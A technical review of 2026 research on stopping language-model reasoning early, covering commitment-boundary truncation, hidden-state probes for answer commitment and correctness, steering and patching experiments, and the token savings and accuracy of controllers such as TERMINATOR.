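In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) collected traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on MATH, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that take many deductions. They cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete the answer. They also asked for an answer with no reasoning, so a trace of n sentences gives n + 1 answers.

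At each cut i they recorded a confidence p_i, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence:

i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_(i−1)

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.22, 0.25, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after each sentence of a five-sentence trace. The boundary is the third sentence, where confidence jumps by 0.60. Scalena and colleagues also sort the cuts into three stages, using the halfway point between the first and last confidence, here 0.55. At cuts below 0.55, the model has no guess. At cuts above 0.55, it has a final guess if its answer matches the one it gives after the full trace, and a mid-guess otherwise.

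In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as big as the second largest, so the answer usually arrives in one sentence rather than gradually. The position of that sentence depended mostly on the model. Across datasets, it came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

A model could become very confident of an answer and later drop it, so the largest jump does not necessarily mark answer commitment. An appendix to the paper defines confidence differently, as the probability of the first token of the final answer, which would mostly prevent this. In practice the two points seem close. Confidence stayed above the halfway point after the boundary in every trace analysed, and the model gave its final answer in nearly all cases where its reasoning was cut after the boundary.

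The reasoning before the boundary often included other answers, or mid-guesses. In the gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH, those with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, and those with none averaged 306. Separate traces for the same question shared most of their mid-guesses, so these are probably plausible mistakes for that question rather than random noise.

All these labels mark agreement with the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model commits to the right answer on 80 questions and to a wrong one on 20. A perfect commitment controller would stop all 100 traces at the boundary, and accuracy would stay at 80%. A perfect correctness controller would stop only at right answers, so it would save no tokens on traces that never reach one, but it could raise accuracy by stopping other traces before the model abandons a right answer. The boundary experiments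 are therefore good evidence about redundant reasoning, but almost no evidence about whether hidden states represent correctness.

Scalena and colleagues also dropped traces where the model answered correctly without any reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces where the final answer and a different intermediate answer began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can. This removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME.

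The first filter excludes the easiest questions, which the model could have answered without reasoning, so the boundary might come earlier in ordinary use. The second, taken literally, would exclude nearly every trace that ends in a wrong answer. Scalena and colleagues can't have applied it that strictly throughout, because full reasoning was right on only 80% of the MATH traces in their early-exit test. Still, the results are weaker evidence about commitment to wrong answers than about commitment to right ones.

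### Corrupting the numbers

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the boundary separates reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that doesn't. They corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. They then asked the model for the answer again and counted how often it stayed the same.

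| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer kept, corruption before the boundary | Answer kept, corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Corruption before the boundary clearly did more damage, but the two conditions also differed in how much correct text the model could read. Corruption after the boundary left an intact derivation, while corruption before it left no later text that might have repeated the calculation correctly. A third condition, with a corrupted beginning and an intact ending, would have shown how much of the gap comes from this difference.

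The second column also shows that the later text can affect the answer. When half the numbers after the boundary were wrong, the model changed its answer in 28% of runs, even though there was a correct derivation earlier in the trace. But the later text rarely changes the answer as long as it agrees with what came before, which is enough to justify cutting it. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, which is a broader claim than these results support. They also warn that it may have uses their test can't detect, such as supporting follow-up questions.

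A reader couldn't find the boundary from the wording. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it. Roughly 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after it.

### A probe for commitment

Finding the boundary by truncation requires generating an extra answer for every sentence, which would take far more computation than it saved. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe to recognise the three stages from the hidden states at the ends of recent sentences. They used half of the MATH questions for training, then tested the probe on other MATH questions and on the other three datasets. The controller stops the reasoning once the probe has predicted "final guess" for k sentences in a row, with k = 2 for the results in the table.

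| Model | Test data | Traces stopped before the boundary | Median delay after the boundary, as a share of the trace | Median share of tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH | 6% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | other datasets | 3–20% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| gemma-4-26B | MATH | 16% | 30% | 55% |
| gemma-4-26B | other datasets | 0% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH | 2% | 19% | 48% |
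| Qwen3-14B | other datasets | 0–21% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The probe transfers unevenly to new datasets. For gemma-4-26B, it never stopped too early on them, though it usually stopped long after the boundary. For the other two models, on at least one new dataset, it stopped about a fifth of the traces before the answer had settled.

The savings of "up to 55%" in the abstract match the highest figure in the last column, which does not account for accuracy. The paper's conclusion gives up to 35%. The results for gpt-oss-20b are more useful because they include both tokens and accuracy. On MATH, stopping at the first "final guess" (k = 1) saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of full reasoning's accuracy. Full reasoning was right 80% of the time, so accuracy fell by about 9 points. Waiting for five predictions in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy, a loss of less than 2 points.

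The same MATH-trained probe saved 25% of tokens on AIME, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. That loss far outweighs the saving, and anyone running the controller on logic puzzles would do better to turn it off.

The probe beat a rule that cut every trace at the same fraction of its length. On MATH, the fixed cuts lowered accuracy to as little as 57%. This comparison fairly tests whether the probe adapts to individual traces, but a real controller couldn't use the fixed rule because it requires knowing a trace's full length in advance. Scalena and colleagues did not compare their probe with other early-exit methods.

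They describe commitment as linearly decodable, but their probe's formula includes a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero before the final weighted sum. The probe is therefore a small neural network, so its success doesn't show that a single weighted sum of the hidden state could decode commitment.

### Recall questions and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They compared three ways to predict the model's final answer from part of a trace: a probe on the hidden states, a forced-answer prompt that makes the model answer at once, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads the text so far and judges which answer the model has settled on. They call reasoning "performative" when the first two methods can already predict the answer but Gemini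 can't.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance accuracy and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy improve over the trace. A difference near 0 means the two improve at about the same rate.

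| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The effect of difficulty is large for DeepSeek-R1 and more modest for gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, probes could decode the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in its small distilled versions, presumably because a larger model can answer more of the questions from recall alone. The size of the gap between probe and reader depends partly on the reader's prompt, which said to answer "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference. This instruction keeps the reader's early accuracy low.

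Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the model mattered more than the task. Much of the disagreement could come from their filters, which discarded every trace where the model was right without reasoning. The early answers on MMLU-Redux come from questions that models can answer without reasoning. Their datasets also contained no simple recall questions. Difficulty probably has a large effect when a test mixes recall with multi-step problems, and a smaller one when all the problems need some reasoning.

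Boppana and colleagues' probe is also more complex than a linear one. It is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, averages the hidden states with those weights, and predicts from the average. Its accuracy in predicting the final answer, averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, was 88%. A linear probe on one token's hidden state reached only 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, which is about chance. So a single hidden state at an arbitrary point rarely reveals which answer the model will give. Predicting correctness is easier in this respect, because researchers usually take the hidden state just after an intermediate answer.

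Boppana and colleagues also asked whether apparent changes of mind are genuine. For 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those traces had 0.020 backtracks, realisations or reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. This fits the finding that words such as "wait" are equally common on both sides of the boundary. Hedging can indicate that a trace is uncertain without marking where the uncertainty ends. They also looked for a change in the probe's confidence within ten steps of each reconsideration, but the results were mixed and varied by model and dataset.

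An answer that is readable early may still change. On one question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer that follows Python 2 syntax rose to 90%. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A controller with a threshold of 90% would have stopped at the first answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also finds that an early readable answer is not necessarily final in models that reason in internal vectors instead of text.

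Such cases seem fairly rare on MMLU-Redux, where early exit with a threshold of 95% kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, with the probe trained only on MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. However, the abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, so the GPQA-Diamond figure is uncertain. The controller takes the probe's prediction as the answer, which works only for multiple choice. As with the commitment boundary, the probe learned to predict the answer the model would give, not whether that answer was correct.

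### Steering along the probe's direction

Truncation changes the text a model can use. Editing the model's hidden states tests more directly whether a correctness signal affects its output. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes several such tests on two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal their probes detected is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates errors but can't be used to correct them.

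Their probe's weights w point in the direction that predicts an error. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector ŵ. During generation they replaced each hidden state h with

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

This multiplies the part of h that lies along ŵ by 1 − α and leaves the rest of h unchanged. At α = 1 that part becomes zero, at α = 2 it changes sign, and at α = 8 it becomes −7 times its original value.

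| α | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

None of these settings helped much. The smaller model did worst at the strongest setting, while the larger model did best there. If these experiments used 200 questions, like the paper's main test set, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so most of the differences could be noise.

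The probe's weights may also be the wrong direction for steering. Suppose the first of a hidden state's two numbers is a correctness signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But right and wrong answers differ, on average, only in the first number, so the direction between their averages is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would also change the second number, which is unrelated to correctness.

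This happens in real models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups the probes separated. The typical cosine similarity was only about 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their probes predicted something other than correctness, but the mismatch comes from how linear classifiers work, so correctness probes could have it too. Steering along the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong traces would have been a better test.

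### Asking the model to try again

In another test, Yuan and colleagues asked the models to revise their answers. Always asking for a revision lowered accuracy from 60% to 57% for the smaller model and from 70% to 67% for the larger. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision left accuracy unchanged. Asking for a revision only when the answer was wrong, which requires the answer key, raised accuracy by 1 point.

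That last result explains the others. The smaller model got about 40 of every 100 questions wrong, and even when it was prompted to revise only after real mistakes, it fixed about one of those 40, so no error signal could have made this method work. The experiment shows that these two models are bad at revising their answers, but it doesn't test whether the signal has a causal role. Yuan and colleagues' attempt to use the probe to pick the best of several traces doesn't test this either, because it only measures how well the probe selects traces.

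### Patching one trace into another

Patching means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. Yuan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and mixed states from the correct trace into a new generation:

h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct

They also subtracted the error direction on the same questions, as in steering.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
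|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement with the correct trace's states | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The model's outputs were incoherent when patching caused the fall to 0%, so that result can't show what one component of the hidden state does. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless emphasise it and call patching their strongest test. Besides correctness, a hidden state encodes what the model has just written, where it is in the calculation and what should come next. Two traces for the same question can differ in all of these at any given token, so mixing their states disrupts much more than the correctness signal. The half-and-half blend did worse than full replacement on both models, which fits this explanation, because an average of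 two states from different places in two solutions may be a state that the model never produces.

Subtracting the error direction, a more selective edit, left the 3B model's accuracy almost unchanged and raised the 7B model's from 33% to 47%. This rise seems to conflict with the claim that the signal has no causal role, but it isn't good evidence against that claim. Every accuracy reported for the 7B model is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests a test of 15 questions and would mean the rise came from two more correct answers. The 3B model's accuracies fit a test of 23 questions. Tests this small could easily miss a real effect or show one that isn't there.

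All of these experiments also measure the wrong outcome for testing whether the signal is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If it is, raising or lowering it should change whether the model checks its work, how confident it says it is, or when it stops, but needn't make the model better at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy after each edit, so their results don't show whether the signal affects these behaviors.

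### Information that resists editing

Even information that a calculation needs can be hard to control by editing hidden states. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of its later training. Addition is useful because the hidden variable is known, namely whether each column receives a carried 1 from the column to its right.

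Linear probes decoded these carries well at nearly every layer. Dalton then tried to change them, using pairs of problems that differed in the carry into one column. A successful edit would change that column's digit by one and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Steering along the probes' directions failed. A method that learns which part of a hidden state to swap succeeded on 1.6% of 64 test pairs for an early checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Directly copying the hidden states of eight tokens failed on all 64 pairs in another set.

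The model may still use carries when it adds, but store them across many tokens and layers or in a form that a single direction can't capture. Or it may use some other method of addition. Dalton says that the failed edits don't show which explanation is right. The same caution applies to correctness signals, which are much harder to define than a carry and which nobody has located as precisely.

### Directions that do change the answer

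Mehrafarin and Konstas had far more success with editing. They gave two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 9,120 questions from 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, common sense and language. Each model answered every question twice, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied each hidden state from the chain, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

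For each question they averaged the recovering states to get c⁺ and the failed states to get c⁻, and built a direction

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model generated anything, they turned the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt, z, to point along d while keeping its length:

z′ = ‖z‖ × d/‖d‖

They made this change once, at one layer, and left the rest of the generation alone.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
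|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Answer only, turned towards the question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| Answer only, turned towards the question's c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Answer only, turned towards the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

When the edit used a separate direction for each question, each model wrote 19 tokens on average, compared with 197 and 245 for the chains of thought. On questions that a model got wrong with both ordinary prompts, the edit produced the right answer 64% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Averaged hidden states from a chain can therefore change answers while leaving the output coherent, so patching doesn't always cause the incoherence that Yuan and colleagues saw.

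A developer could not reproduce these accuracies on new questions, because every direction was built using the answer key. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the recovering states because they led to the right answer. To get a true-or-false question right, it is enough to find some states that lead the model to answer "True" and others that lead it to answer "False", then use the key to choose which to average. On Boolean expressions, Llama was right only 7% of the time when its hidden state was turned towards the failed average, c⁻, although guessing would give 50%. These averages therefore probably encode a particular answer, right or wrong, at least on questions with few options.

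This explanation is less complete for arithmetic. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9% to 86%, and it wrote an average of 39 tokens, often including short calculations. A state would rarely produce the right number by luck, so the chain's hidden states must contain something useful about the specific problem. Part of the gain also comes from a general push to write out steps. GSM8K and multi-step arithmetic were the only tasks where a direction averaged over the whole task helped by more than ten points.

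Across all 25 tasks, the averaged directions had no effect, even on the questions used to build them. A model trained to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone also failed to improve accuracy. When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned the state fully towards c⁺ at every generated token instead of once, accuracy fell to 6% for both models. Steering during generation, the method Yuan and colleagues used, can therefore fail even with a target that works well in a single edit.

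A correctness probe uses the same weights for every question, so its direction is closer to the task's average direction than to the one specific to a question. If the average direction can't turn wrong answers into right ones, a probe's direction probably can't either. Yuan and colleagues are therefore probably right that pushing hidden states along a shared error direction won't repair faulty reasoning. Their wider claim, that the signal has no causal effect on what the model does, remains untested. Both their edits and the successful ones were made in chat models, not in models that write long reasoning traces.

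### Why a controller doesn't need a causal signal

A controller only reads the probe's score and doesn't need to change the hidden states. Suppose it stops the reasoning whenever the score is at least 0.9, and 92% of the answers at those points are right. Then 92% of the answers it stops at will be right, whether the model uses the signal behind the score or only produces it as a by-product.

The correlation between probe score and correctness does have to hold when a controller uses the probe to stop the reasoning. Reading a hidden state doesn't alter it, so the states up to the stopping point are the same as they would have been without the controller. A probe that worked on complete traces should therefore work equally well on live ones for similar questions. Editing the hidden states or training the model to raise its probe score could change the score without changing the answers, so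 the probe might not work as well after either.

Early exit assumes that when the controller ends the reasoning, the model will give the answer that the probe scored. Truncating the reasoning tests this directly. In every gpt-oss-20b AIME trace that Scalena and colleagues kept, the text up to the commitment boundary was enough to reproduce the full trace's answer. Before that boundary, the model may answer differently when interrupted, so early exit could lose right answers even with an accurate correctness probe if the controller acts on a result that the model has only partly worked out.

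## Replay experiments: stopping when the probe is confident

The simplest controller ends the reasoning when the probe's score reaches a fixed threshold. Researchers usually test such controllers by replay, which means storing a model's complete traces and working out afterwards where the controller would have stopped each one. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear probe could save about a fifth of one model's tokens on MATH with no measured loss of accuracy. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger predictor on four benchmarks and saved about a third of each trace on average, but lost 2 to 6 percentage points of accuracy.

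### The threshold controller

Nguyen and colleagues divide any early-exit method into four parts: a rule for when to check the trace, a way to score it, a rule for whether to stop, and the text that ends the reasoning. With a correctness probe, the controller works like this:

1. The model writes its trace until it reaches a checkpoint, such as the end of a paragraph that contains an answer.
2. The controller reads the hidden state of the last token.
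3. The probe turns that hidden state into a score, which estimates the probability that the current answer is right.
4. The controller compares the score with the threshold. If the score is too low, the model carries on to the next checkpoint.
5. If the score is high enough, the controller inserts the end-of-thinking token.
6. The model writes its final answer from the shortened trace, and the controller collects it.

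Suppose a trace would run to 3,600 tokens, and the probe gives scores of 0.35, 0.62, 0.91 and 0.97 at 600, 1,400, 2,100 and 3,600 tokens. A threshold of 0.85 stops the trace at 2,100 tokens and saves 1,500 tokens, or 42%. A threshold of 0.6 would stop it at 1,400 and save 61%, but the probe's score of 0.62 implies a 38% chance that the answer at that point is wrong. A threshold of 0.95 would save nothing, because the score doesn't reach it until the end of the trace.

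The percentage saved is smaller if the total includes the final answer. If the model writes 300 tokens after the trace in either case, the controller saves 1,500 tokens out of 3,900, or 38%. Nguyen and colleagues also count any text the model writes only to help the controller decide. Methods that repeatedly ask for trial answers can need a lot of this text, but a hidden-state probe needs none.

### How stopping changes accuracy

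Each question has two answers to compare, one from early exit and one from full reasoning. Early exit's accuracy is the share of questions where both answers are right plus the share where only the early one is. Full reasoning's accuracy is the share where both are right plus the share where only the full one is. Subtracting the second from the first gives

change in accuracy = share (early right, full wrong) − share (early wrong, full right)

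Early exit changes accuracy only on questions where either the early answer or the full-reasoning answer is right, but not both. Stopping on a wrong answer therefore doesn't lower accuracy if full reasoning would also have failed. For example, suppose full reasoning gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the controller stops at a wrong answer on ten questions and at a right answer on the other questions it stops. If full reasoning also gets those ten wrong, early exit loses no accuracy. If full reasoning gets all ten right, early exit loses ten percentage points, minus one point for each question that it gets right and full reasoning gets wrong.

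Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, counted how often stopping early changed the answer in 3,420 stored traces from two reasoning models. Their controller repeatedly asks the model for a trial answer and stops once the last 12 agree, without using a probe. In 216 traces, it stopped at an answer that the model later dropped. Stopping lost a right answer that full reasoning reached in 155 of those traces and kept a right answer that the model later abandoned in 16. In the other 45, both answers were wrong. If every trace counts equally, the net change in accuracy is (16 − 155)/3,420, a loss of about 4 percentage points.

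The decision to stop should therefore depend on the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now (p_now) and if it continues (p_end). Stopping changes the expected accuracy by p_now − p_end. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give an example with two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending right. The current answer is 75% likely to be right in one and 25% in the other, so stopping gains 25 points on the first and loses 25 on the second. A probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be right gives both traces the same score.

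Zhang and colleagues' probe estimates p_now, which is more useful than p_end for a cautious controller. Since p_end can't exceed 1, stopping at a score of 0.91 lowers expected accuracy by at most 9 points if the score is well calibrated. A low score is harder to act on, because the model may be about to correct itself or may never solve the problem, in which case stopping would lose nothing. A threshold controller lets the trace run in both cases, so it can waste many tokens on questions the model can't answer.

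The score also has to be well calibrated at the points where the controller stops, and good calibration over all intermediate answers doesn't guarantee this. A trace that repeats a right answer five times adds five right answers to the calibration data, but the controller acts only on the first score to cross the threshold. If early answers are right less often than later ones with the same score, the controller will make more mistakes than expected from the calibration error.

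Stopping can also improve accuracy when the model would otherwise have abandoned a right answer, but Zhou and colleagues found that the possible improvement in mathematics was small. They took 379 places where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a right answer to a MATH problem, and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and in 348 of the places all four continuations kept the right answer. An ideal controller that used the answer key to stop each trace at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for the 7B version, while saving 39% of the tokens. These gains were measured on 110 and 80 traces respectively, and both intervals start at zero.

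Guan and colleagues also found little accuracy to recover on MATH, but much more on graduate-level science questions, so a controller may improve accuracy more outside mathematics. On MATH, its main benefit is saving tokens.

### A linear probe on MATH

Zhang and colleagues tested the threshold controller on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the 500 MATH test questions and a limit of 10,000 tokens per trace. The probe they had selected for this model and dataset was linear. They went through the intermediate answers in each stored trace in order, cut the trace at the first one whose probe score exceeded the threshold, and took that answer as final. If no score exceeded the threshold, they kept the full trace. For comparison, they tested a rule that stopped every trace after the same number of intermediate answers.

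| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 88.6% | – |
| Threshold 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 87.4% | not given |
| Fixed number of answers, at a similar cost to threshold 0.8 | about 82.5% | not given |

With a threshold of 0.85, the controller got two fewer questions right than full reasoning. If it lost six questions and gained four, for example, the standard error would be about three questions, or 0.6 points, and the true change could be anything from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of 0.8. The probe and the fixed rule differ by nearly 5 points, or about 25 questions, which is unlikely to be chance.

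Zhang and colleagues chose 0.85 or 0.9 as a good threshold after seeing results on the test questions. A developer would have to choose in advance, perhaps with one of the methods that offer a statistical guarantee. Mo and colleagues show how misleading it can be to choose and judge a rule on the same data. Of the 3,520 versions of their trial-answer rule, 478 met at least one of their targets for accuracy and savings on the training questions, but none did on separate development questions. Zhang and colleagues compared far fewer settings, so the problem is probably much smaller in their results.

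The comparison with the fixed rule shows that the probe adapts to the question, but a probe that detected only difficulty could do that too. Suppose 100 traces of equal length each have four intermediate answers at equal intervals. On 80 easy questions the first answer is already right, and on 20 hard ones only the fourth is. A probe that recognises easy questions stops those 80 traces at the first answer, which saves 60% of all tokens and loses no accuracy. A fixed rule that stops after the second answer saves 50% and gets all 20 hard questions wrong. The probe does better on both measures without detecting whether any particular answer is right. To separate the two abilities, researchers would need to compare the correctness probe with a controller that chooses each stopping point from a single difficulty score for the question.

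The checkpoints in this test also relied on information that a live controller wouldn't have. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the complete trace and the answer key when it marked the intermediate answers, and the way Zhang and colleagues merged chunks could depend on text the model hadn't written yet. A live controller would have to find its own checkpoints, for example at every paragraph that begins with "wait". Some of these would come where there is no answer to score, and the probe wasn't trained on such cases. This would probably reduce the savings somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

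The result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one dataset, with a probe trained on questions from that dataset. The same probe was badly calibrated on AIME, so a threshold that is safe on MATH may not be safe there. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that stopping with a probe saved up to 500 to 900 tokens per question, with a 1% to 5% loss in accuracy, in many settings. A general probe saved about as much as probes trained for each task. This is encouraging for transfer, but it doesn't show that one threshold would suit every task.

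### TERMINATOR

Nagle and colleagues trained a predictor to recognise when a model first reaches the answer it will eventually give, whether or not that answer is right. Like Scalena and colleagues' probe, it detects something close to answer commitment.

For the training labels, the researchers collected about 110,000 traces from each model on questions in mathematics, programming and science. A separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, extracted the final answer from the text after each trace, looked for the passage where the trace first derived that answer, and checked that the passage contained it. If the check failed, Qwen tried again with a list of the rejected passages. A simple text search would not be enough, because a number such as 42 may appear in a calculation long before the trace derives it as the answer. Tokens before the trace first derived the answer got the label 0, and the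 rest got the label 1.

This process produced labels for 75% of Qwen3-8B's traces. The traces it failed on had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the labeled ones, so the training data contain too few of the long, winding traces where stopping is hardest. Nagle and colleagues checked 30 labels by hand on AIME and GPQA traces and found that 29 followed a genuine derivation of the answer.

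The predictor is a copy of the model's last layer with a small classifier on top. For Qwen3-8B, it has about 193 million parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe. The predictor takes the last-layer hidden states of the whole trace so far as input and produces a probability at every token. The controller stops the reasoning once at least six of the last ten probabilities exceed 0.7.

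Smaller classifiers that read only the current token's hidden state had F1 scores 10% to 17% lower. Boppana and colleagues similarly found that an attention probe predicted the final answer much better than a linear probe at arbitrary points in a trace. A token in the middle of a later check may carry little information about an answer that appeared 1,000 tokens earlier.

Nagle and colleagues tested TERMINATOR on MATH-500, AIME 2025, HumanEval (programming problems) and GPQA. They shortened the same stored traces used to measure full reasoning, and had the model write a new answer from each shortened trace. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

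| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, TERMINATOR | Average share of each trace saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 77.9% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3% | 80.4% | 31% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 86.6% | 80.7% | 35% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.4% | 83.4% | 36% |

The results depend heavily on the benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR saved an average of 55% of each trace on MATH-500 and lost only 0.4 points. On GPQA it saved 14% and lost 2.3 points, and on AIME it saved 29% and lost 5 points. These percentages are averaged over traces, so a short trace counts as much as a long one. The drop in the average number of tokens is a better estimate of the compute saved. On AIME, that number fell by 24%, from 14,499 to 10,970.

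The timing of the stops probably explains much of the loss on AIME. In 93% of MATH-500 traces, the answer first appeared in the first 70% of the trace, and the typical stop came 6 or 7 tokens later. The vote alone takes 6 tokens. On AIME, 34% of the answers first appeared in the last fifth of the trace, and for these the typical stop came before the answer did. The model then had to answer from unfinished reasoning, so TERMINATOR tended to fail on the traces that needed most of their length.

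Nagle and colleagues also retrained Thought Calibration, a method that uses linear probes for correctness. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, it saved only 6% of each trace on average, at 90.1% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for TERMINATOR. This saving can't be taken as the limit for linear probes, because Thought Calibration had far less training data and its controller averaged the scores of ten reasoning steps, which delays every stop. Zhang and colleagues' linear probe saved four times as much on the same benchmark, though with a different model and a less realistic choice of checkpoints.

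Nagle and colleagues also tested whether the predictor needs to check every token. A version that checked only at paragraph breaks averaged 61.9% accuracy and saved 76% of each trace, while the full version averaged 77.9% and saved 32%. They conclude that checking every token is necessary. But both versions used the same threshold, and the paragraph version stopped much earlier. A higher threshold might have recovered most of the lost accuracy, so a fair comparison would set both versions to save the same number of tokens.

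TERMINATOR often stopped later when it was trained on one subject and tested on another. After training on programming problems alone, it saved only 4% of each trace on GPQA. Stopping late reduces the savings but does little harm to accuracy. However, Nguyen and colleagues found much larger accuracy losses when they retrained TERMINATOR for other models.

Nagle and colleagues also measured speed by running the controller live on a subset of MATH-500, one question at a time. The average time per question for Qwen3-8B fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though the predictor slowed the model by about 11% per token. Building the labelled data took an estimated 1,416 GPU-hours. They estimate that a controller that cut token use by 30% would save that much GPU time over about 200,000 questions with 16,000-token traces.

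### From stored traces to live use

Nguyen and colleagues state that replay and live use give the same stopping decisions when the text so far, the generation settings and the scores are all the same, and the controller does not alter the reasoning as it goes. A controller that only reads hidden states meets the last condition, but a method that steers them or discourages the word "wait" does not, so researchers have to test it live.

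Replay also shows how each trace would have ended, which the accuracy formula requires. In live use, a stopped trace has no ending, so nobody can tell whether full reasoning would have corrected the answer. Developers could send some users' questions to the controller and others to full reasoning, but with accuracy near 88.6%, they would need about 8,000 questions in each group to reduce the standard error of the difference to half a percentage point. If stopping changes whether the answer is right on 2% of questions, replay needs only about 800 questions for the same precision.

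However, Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't show what the model would have written if it had been stopped, because they used the answer already in the trace and never inserted the end-of-thinking token. The model might have given a different answer. It might also have used up some of the saved tokens by continuing to reason in the final answer, a failure that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Nagle and colleagues avoided part of this problem by generating a new answer after each cut.

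A limit on the length of stored traces can make early exit look better than it is. If the limit cuts off a trace before the model finishes, full reasoning may count as wrong on a question the model would have solved with more tokens. Stopping early at the right answer then counts as a gain. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 44% of the traces, compared with 11% at 16,384 tokens.

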